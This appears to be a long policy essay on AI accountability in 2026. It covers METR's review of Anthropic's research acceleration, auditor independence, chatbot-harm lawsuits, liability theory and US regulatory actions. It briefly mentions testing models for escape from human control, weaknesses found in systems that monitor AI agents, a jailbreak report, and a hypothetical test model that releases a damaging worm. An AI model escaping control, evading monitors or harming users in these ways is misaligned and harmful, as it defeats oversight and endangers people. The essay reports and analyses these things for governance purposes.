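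METR's review still had limits. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models. METR also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The review resembled the auditing plan's AAL-2 in its length and interviews but lacked some of the tests and records that AAL-2 requires. It addressed only one question and was never meant to cover the whole company.

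METR concluded, though not unanimously, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 if METR includes other developers' models. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but described that estimate as very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

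**Redactions.** Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so it published a list of the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, these included estimates of algorithmic progress, bottlenecks and forecasts.

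Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is plausible, because a description of how one company doubled its pace would be useful to its rivals. But the redactions leave the public unable to check the conclusion. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that they made METR's work harder to verify, according to Brinsa. Ajeya Cotra points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the removed material includes the reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version either.

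### What METR made of Anthropic's own report

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assesses what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's policy.

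Anthropic meets that threshold, as Cotra explains it, if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had access to the confidential version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and the company acknowledged that the true figure might be higher than two but thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the confidential figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

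The number was 1.97, so "not yet by a factor of 2" was literally true, and a regulator would struggle to prove that it was a false statement. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the number was, and an outsider had to read both versions to find out. This is probably the best example so far of what a well-informed reviewer can add to a company's own disclosure.

It is less clear whether the review changed anything. Anthropic stated in its amended share filing on 10 November, five days after METR published the review, that it had met the threshold. But it had already told investors at the start of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The review may have hastened the statement, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

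### Can a reviewer that needs access be independent?

METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It doesn't need the money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its own updates. It therefore avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted the audits in Gujarat, but it depends on developers for access.

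METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about the limits on METR's independence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for signs that AI agents could escape human control. The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier agreements, but any of them could have withdrawn partway through without the public finding out. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and challenged redactions only if they seemed important. It explained that its work relies on good relationships with the companies. One reader commented that evaluators need these relationships more than companies need to be evaluated.

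METR faced similar pressures in the November assessment. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict checked that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

The terms of these reviews have varied considerably. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report, and disclosed that the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not redact anything, but a veto matters even if the company never uses it, because readers can't know whether it has stopped some other review from appearing.

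METR's record is some evidence against the sceptics. It has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that the company may have missed its own warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would probably not have published either finding. During three-week exercises inside Anthropic and OpenAI, METR's staff also found weaknesses in the systems that the companies use to monitor their own AI agents, which METR described in March and October 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this.

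These reviews took place because the companies agreed to them, and the least careful developers are presumably the least likely to agree. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes going further by giving a METR team "employee-like access" and working with other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and should not, for instance, own shares in the company they assess, but it still decides who meets its criteria. Mowshowitz backs a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company and read METR's full assessment. This would give evidence that the public lacks to a forum that Anthropic can't dismiss.

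### How the Illinois audit compares

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor measures against | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | State pollution limits | Reports went to the regulator |
| Gujarat, trial | A lottery | A central pool | State pollution limits, with back-checks | Reports went to the regulator |
| New York City, hiring tools | The employer | The employer | No pass mark | A summary, if the employer considers itself covered |
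| EU, large platforms | The platform | The platform | Duties in the law | The report without confidential parts |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Agreement between the two | METR took no fee | METR's own methods | The conclusions and some of the evidence |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Mostly the developer's own framework | A summary and a redacted copy |

Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. SB 315 forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor can still worry about losing the client next year. Nobody repeats a sample of the auditor's work to check it, and the law doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor. Publication may help a little, because an auditor that approves a developer shortly before a scandal will suffer some embarrassment. Gujarat's auditors largely escaped this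 because only the plant and the regulator received their reports.

The Illinois auditor has a stronger right to information than METR had, so a developer couldn't simply drop a relevant check halfway through, as Anthropic did. A developer also can't veto the audit or withdraw from it silently.

But an Illinois audit covers only the developer's legal framework and the duties that go with it. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is part of its voluntary policy, so an auditor might never examine the question on which METR's review was most informative.

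The technology trade group Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315, complaining that its audit requirement was "all liability and no standards". In *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, da Costa reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, although they would have to pay for the audits.

The complaint about liability is weak, because a developer that broke the law or its own framework would be liable even without an auditor. The complaint about standards is more serious. SB 315 gives auditors a legal standard, since they can compare what the developer did with what it promised, but it provides no common method for deciding whether, say, a test for bioweapons risk was any good. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, raised the same problem in its response to OpenAI's proposal for a federal law with third-party audits. It argued that the evaluation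 methods and certified assessors such a law would rely on do not yet exist. It added that, with only about five leading developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

One reply is that audits don't begin until 2028, which da Costa expects will give firms time to develop methods. Brundage and colleagues would also start with the limited audits already possible and raise the standard as methods improve. Starting this way seems reasonable, because an auditor can find out whether a developer skipped a test it had promised to run without having a perfect test of dangerous abilities. But the promise must be specific enough to check, and the documents developers have written so far to satisfy the law contain fewer such promises than their voluntary policies do.

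## What courts have decided about AI harm

A court can order a company to hand over its records and make its managers testify under oath, whereas auditors see only what a developer or a statute allows. People who blame AI systems for deaths, lost jobs and bad advice have filed dozens of lawsuits, but very few have ended in a judgment.

An American lawsuit begins with untested allegations. The company usually asks the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. If the case survives, the ruling may influence later cases, but it doesn't establish that the company did anything wrong. That normally takes a trial, which a settlement avoids.

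| Case | What a court has decided | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Most claims could go ahead | Settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Nothing on duty, defect or causation | Pending with other ChatGPT cases |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The airline was liable for its chatbot's wrong advice | Decided in February 2024 |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | A software supplier can be sued as the employers' agent | Age claims allowed to proceed collectively in May 2025 |
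| Florida against OpenAI | No known ruling on liability | Filed in June 2026 |
| Eight other states against OpenAI | No known ruling on liability | Filed in October 2026 |
| Public Citizen and others against five developers | No known ruling on liability | Filed in November 2026 |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The Character.AI app lets people chat with artificial characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to several of them, mostly imitations of figures from *Game of Thrones*, and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders, and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the technology.

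In May 2025, a judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the plaintiff's claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The ruling addresses several arguments that developers have since raised in other cases.

The defendants argued that the app is a service, so product liability law doesn't apply. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, but a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit over a car crash. Some of Garcia's complaints were about the app's design. She said it did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering. The judge held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects like these "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

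The line between design and expression will be hard to draw in other cases. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. But if a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, the developer can argue that the reply is expression, while the family can argue that it resulted from defective training.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case, because the chatbots' output was speech that users had a right to receive. The judge agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she found that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she was "not prepared" to hold that they were "at this stage". She did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected, either. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*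 warns that early wins like this may give claimants false hope.

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, but the judge let the claims against it proceed on two grounds. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and helped to integrate that technology, which could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component. She also alleged that Google knew of the dangers from its own research and supplied computing services tailored to the start-up, which could amount to aiding and abetting. An aiding and abetting claim would probably fail against a supplier of routine services that anyone can buy.

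No court decided whether these allegations were true. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Google and Character.AI had also agreed "in principle" to settle similar suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The ruling doesn't bind other judges, and no appeal court reviewed it.

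### Raine and the other ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after he died by suicide at 16. According to the law firm Anderson Kill's summary of the complaint, they allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him technical information about methods. Their claims rely on negligence and strict product liability. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It blamed his misuse of the product and argued that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

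Neither side's account has been tested at trial. As of the first half of 2026, the court had not resolved duty, defect or causation in Raine, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) now groups Raine with other cases before a single judge, who can decide shared questions once, though each family still has to prove its own case.

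The consolidated group of product liability actions against OpenAI had twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more, Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. On 1 December the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

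Some rulings in such cases are easy to overrate. In 2026 a federal judge let a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide go ahead but did not decide whether OpenAI was to blame. OpenAI had argued only that a similar case was already pending in a state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, so the judge decided only where the parties could litigate.

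### The four elements of negligence

A claimant who sues a company for negligence must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached this duty, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

Duty is often the easiest element to establish. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that American law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property. A company owes this duty to anyone it foreseeably puts at risk, including people who are not its customers.

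Suicide cases are harder because the law ordinarily requires a company to prevent a suicide only if it has the person in its custody, as a hospital does. Garcia's lawyers argued that control over the chatbots was enough, but they cited no legal authority for this. The judge instead applied a broader Florida rule, under which anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions.

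Duty is also contested when a user attacks someone else. OpenAI faces several suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In response to one, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, may have a stronger argument. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026).

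Knowing that someone may be dangerous doesn't automatically create a legal duty to report them. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The Tumbler Ridge families may need a court to extend this reasoning from therapists to a company that has a vast number of users and knows most of them only through their conversations.

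Many AI developers have published warnings about misuse, which makes it harder for them to call that misuse unforeseeable. But van der Merwe et al. note that courts have sometimes shielded gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, because they thought such liability would be bad for society or hard for courts to manage. States have differed over liability for guns, and they could differ over AI too.

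Common practice is relevant but not decisive when courts decide whether a company breached its duty. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugboats didn't have one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later expressed this idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

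*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $20 million and reduce the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. The testing would avoid $50 million of expected harm, so skipping it would be negligent. For an age check or a crisis hotline message, *B* is small and the claimant has a good argument. For a new kind of accident with a frontier model, nobody has a reliable figure for *P*, and each side will hire experts to defend its own.

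Causation is probably the weakest element in the suicide cases. The claimant must show that the death would not have happened without the breach and that it was a foreseeable result. Chat logs are unusually good evidence of what the product did. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who also died, told KQED that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. But a log can't show what the boy would have done without the chatbot. Sewell Setzer had been diagnosed with anxiety, and his therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. At trial, a defendant would have used both facts to dispute causation.

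Other victims may never discover that AI was involved. Even if the police catch a thief who used a chatbot, the victim would have to prove that better safeguards would have prevented the theft.

Damage is easy to prove when someone has died, but some kinds of harm have no clear remedy. The judge in Garcia dismissed the mother's own claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the chatbots had no physical contact with her son and she was not present during the conversations. A voter who saw AI-written propaganda has no obvious claim, however much it influenced an election.

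### Safety frameworks as evidence

A voluntary safety standard can gain legal force through negligence law. Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts could already judge what was reasonable using the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards institute NIST. Courts also treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence.

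A company's own rules can also be used as evidence against it. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed a police department's driving rules as evidence of how carefully an officer should have driven. A claimant could similarly show a jury that a developer's safety framework described a test as necessary and that the developer then released a model without running it. This would give a voluntary promise some legal weight even where no statute enforces it.

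A company's own rules are evidence of reasonable care but don't define it. New York's highest court held in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005) that breaking an internal rule isn't negligence if the rule demands more than ordinary care. If it were, companies would have a reason to lower their standards, which California's SB 53 already gives them. Courts also generally exclude later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them.

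A bigger limit for now is that safety frameworks mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while most of the injury suits concern suicide, delusions and violence by users. OpenAI's advice to parents and its rules on how ChatGPT should respond to a user in crisis would be more useful to the Raine family than its thresholds for biological weapons.

Under the tugboat case, complying with a standard is also not a complete defence for a developer. Compliance is useful evidence of care, but a court can still decide that the whole industry was careless. Following regulations doesn't normally protect a company either, unless the legislature has said that it does.

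### Companies that deploy or supply AI

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a very small case, but the airline was found liable. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

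Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline had a duty to make sure the information on its website was accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. In February 2024 it awarded him C$650.88 in damages and about C$160 in interest and fees.

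The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and this case was simple because the advice was plainly wrong, Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and he could calculate his loss exactly. Still, the tribunal clearly rejected the deployer's attempt to blame its software.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the supplier of recruitment software instead of the employers that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and never got one. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring decisions to its software. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, but allowed the claims that its software had a discriminatory effect to go ahead.

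In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective claim about age discrimination. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Neither ruling decides whether the software discriminates. But the case offers people a way to sue together over harm that is too small or too hard to detect for most of them to sue alone, since one screening system may have treated them all the same way.

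### State suits over OpenAI's safety claims

State attorneys general have mostly accused OpenAI of misleading the public. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including to parents, while knowing that it was dangerous. It links ChatGPT to suicides, mass shootings and addiction among children, and accuses OpenAI of running advertisements that don't mention the chatbot can be wrong.

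Florida relies on its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on public nuisance. It asks the court to stop the alleged conduct and to hold Altman personally liable, claiming that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production. Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a coalition of states was also investigating OpenAI. According to the article, a spokesperson said the company took the states' concerns seriously and was cooperating.

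On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states used the same lawyers and much of the same text but filed separately, so the claims are before nine state courts, counting Florida's. The states again mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

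OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

These suits avoid some of the difficulties the families face. A state that proves deception generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It can also treat a voluntary safety promise as a statement to consumers. The eight states cite, for example, OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research. If a court accepts that argument, a company could be penalised for breaking safety promises it advertises, even if no AI statute requires it to keep them.

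The penalties could also be much larger than under SB 53. Consumer-protection laws typically allow injunctions, repayment to consumers, and a penalty for each violation. Florida's penalty is up to $10,000 for a wilful violation, so a hundred such violations could bring the same penalty as the maximum for one breach of SB 53. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, though a judge would have to decide how to count violations.

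The states still have to show that specific statements were misleading. OpenAI can argue that phrases such as "safety is core to our mission" are puffery, the courts' term for claims too vague for anyone to rely on. A statement about an age rating or a share of computing power is easier to test, so this kind of law also gives companies a reason to be vague. The nuisance claim could also fail. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid award against Johnson & Johnson, holding that public nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. Courts elsewhere have disagreed, and California now relies on nuisance in its suit over the Hugging Face attack.

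### A suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported that month. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

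Those warnings are useful evidence because a company would struggle to dismiss what its own chief executive said. But the groups face serious legal obstacles, and the first is showing that they have the right to sue. Since a ballot measure in 2004, a private claimant under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The state's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it held in a case against the insurer Aetna that staff time spent countering a practice can count as a loss. The groups would need to show that they spent resources in this way, beyond what they spent on the lawsuit.

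The plaintiffs would then have to persuade a judge that developing frontier models is unfair to the public, even though the legislature chose to regulate it rather than ban it. SB 53 may not protect the companies completely, because it doesn't expressly permit dangerous development. But California judges can decline a case that would require them to settle complex economic policy, and whether to halt an industry seems like a decision for legislators.

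An injunction also usually requires evidence that serious harm is likely, and a warning that AI might cause a catastrophe may be too general. The court would have to decide which models are too advanced and supervise compliance, while developers outside its jurisdiction could continue. The suit seems unlikely to stop development, but it could still be valuable if it lasts long enough for the groups to obtain internal documents about the risks.

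### What lawsuits can and cannot do

Courts may contribute most by compelling evidence. In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's president, Greg Brockman, had to read the jury entries from his private diary, including remarks about turning the nonprofit into a business. Weeks later, Florida quoted the diary in its complaint to argue that OpenAI had misled the public about its mission. No auditor or disclosure law would have produced this evidence, which Florida could use because it came out in a lawsuit about something else.

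Courts can also compensate victims, which regulators often can't, and issue public findings that others can rely on. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The case was about social media, but lawyers in the chatbot cases will study the verdict closely because the design claims are similar.

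The vast majority of viable injury claims settle, and a settlement often pays the family without producing a public finding. If Garcia had gone to trial, a jury might have decided whether the app's design contributed to the death. Instead, the two companies settled, which they may have done because they expected to lose or because a trial would have been expensive and painful for everyone.

Lawsuits are also slow. Almost two years passed between Sewell Setzer's death and the settlement, and this was a relatively quick case. Developers release several generations of models in that time, so a court may judge a product that nobody uses any more. Van der Merwe et al. see one advantage in this, since the threat of a long and costly case can itself make companies more careful.

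A court can order a company to stop before it causes harm, but usually only if a specific danger is imminent. Damages also do little about losses that exceed a company's assets, as Shavell's model shows, and judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they consider full liability unfair or unworkable. These are good reasons to treat lawsuits as a supplement to safety rules, as van der Merwe et al. also recommend.

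### Should careful developers pay too?

Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm even if it had been careful. The strongest reason for it is that claimants would struggle to prove carelessness, because the developer has the test records and understands the model better than any court. A developer that had to pay regardless of fault would look for precautions that no judge would think to require, and would consider the remaining risk when deciding whether to release a model.

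American law applies strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Courts consider how large the danger is, whether reasonable care can remove it, how common the activity is and how much it benefits society. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and some of the risks could be enormous, so there is some basis for comparing frontier AI development to these activities.

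The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts use smaller accidents to make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose a careless release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 million of harm and a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 million, but a company that caused it would go bankrupt and pay only a fraction of the $1 trillion. To make the company bear the full expected cost, a court could add $100 million in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident occurs, since 1 per cent of $100 million is $1 million.

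The US Supreme Court has made such awards difficult. It held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's method would produce an award of exactly ten times the compensation in this example, and with a somewhat larger catastrophic risk, the multiple could easily be a hundred. A legislature might have to create a separate scheme. Kierans and colleagues describe one model from nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It ensures quick compensation after an accident but caps the industry's liability at the insurance available, so it doesn't make companies bear the full risk either.

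Opponents of strict liability argue that it would discourage useful products. A developer captures only part of the benefit when its model helps a doctor find a tumour, but it would have to pay in full when the model contributes to an injury. It could also have to pay for harm that the user was better placed to prevent. In the suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

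Claimants would still have to prove causation under strict liability. The Raine family, for example, would have to prove that a defect in ChatGPT led to their son's death. Claimants can also sometimes win without strict liability. In the case against Meta and YouTube, the court refused to extend product liability to social media, but the jury still found negligence.

The argument for strict liability is strongest when a model causes damage with no user involved. Van der Merwe and his co-authors described a hypothetical case in 2024 in which a model being tested writes a computer worm that escapes and damages millions of machines. Courts usually stop applying strict liability for dangerous activities once a company has sold the dangerous object, which would exclude most claims about chatbots. In the worm example, the developer still has control of the model, and the victims could not have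 protected themselves by using it more carefully.

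## How regulators have used their powers

Regulators can step in earlier than courts, which usually act after someone has been hurt. American officials did so several times in 2026, although Congress had given no agency specific power over the safety of frontier models. They used export controls, consumer protection law, informal requests and a voluntary pledge.

| Action | Legal basis | Demand | Response | Result |
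|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release access, from June | Executive order, no new statute | Up to 30 days with the models most capable of hacking | Developers may choose to take part | Terms still secret in November |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models, June | Export controls | No use by foreigners | Anthropic withdrew two models | Models back on 1 July |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, June | A request | First release only to vetted organisations | OpenAI complied | Full release in July |
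| White House Accord, September | None | Controls, monitoring, audits, board oversight | Six companies signed | Auditors due by the end of December |
| Federal Trade Commission probe | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Documents and testimony | Anthropic warned investors of costs | Investigation open |

### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would presumably not qualify.

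Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together. The purpose was to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public might wait longer.

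The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The legal website Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would permit it and Congress has passed no new one, and that courts would quickly block the attempt.

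Trump's AI framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A consultant told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for leading Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Voluntary access depends on the developer wanting to cooperate with Washington.

### Nineteen days in June

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The government had banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, calls the move chaotic. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. An online service can't easily verify every user's nationality, which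 is probably why everyone lost access to the models. Both models returned on 1 July.

A report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, apparently triggered the decision, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The article calls the decision arbitrary because it was made without formal testing or an agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous to release. It also notes that the decision came after the model's release, when customers already relied on it.

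Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the restriction to pressure from the administration. The full release followed in July.

Officials had until about 1 August to design the framework, so they intervened against both companies before there were any settled rules to apply.

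### Is it a licensing system?

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events amount to licensing in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, similarly calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

No law required OpenAI to obtain a licence, which is permission a company needs before it may act. But two weeks before OpenAI received the government's polite request, it had seen the government take a rival's models off the market. In Schelling's terms, the government had made its threat credible by carrying it out. OpenAI would naturally have considered what might happen if it refused.

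However, OpenAI's restricted release lasted weeks at most, and no official can cite the June order as authority to block a model. Just Security's prediction about the courts is also reassuring, but only if a developer is willing to sue. A developer that wants the government's goodwill for its next model may prefer to comply, and then no judge would consider whether the demand was lawful.

The administration's approach compares poorly with ordinary licensing. A drug maker can read the American regulator's criteria for approval, learn why the regulator refused and challenge the refusal in court, but in June 2026 a developer had no published criteria to read. Lawfare's description seems fair for that month, at least. It is harder to judge how the system has worked since August.

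### Who can question the regulator?

Bovens defined accountability with public bodies in mind, so his definition applies to regulators as well as companies. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration finished its AI testing framework in early August but declined to publish it. De Mooy (2026) called it "secretive" that same week in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still refusing to release it.

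Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If officials published the hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn something useful. But these risks don't justify hiding the procedure, because officials could publish who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can object without revealing the tests.

The usual forums can do little with what is left:

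- **Courts.** The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that has agreed to a delay may also have no formal decision to challenge. The main export control statute, from 2018, exempts most decisions under it from ordinary judicial review, although a company can still argue that a decision was unconstitutional.
- **Congress.** Committees can summon officials and read classified material, but members cannot freely repeat what they learn.
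- **The public.** Freedom of information law exempts properly classified documents. Many of a developer's own employees probably lack the clearance to read them too.

The administration can therefore get an explanation from a developer far more easily than anyone can get one from the administration. As a result, officials could punish a company they dislike or allow a dangerous model from one they favour. Transformer notes that the government's relationship with Anthropic was already so poor that it was hard to tell whether the June withdrawal was about safety at all. Published reasons would have helped Anthropic if the motive was political, and the administration if it wasn't.

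### The White House Accord

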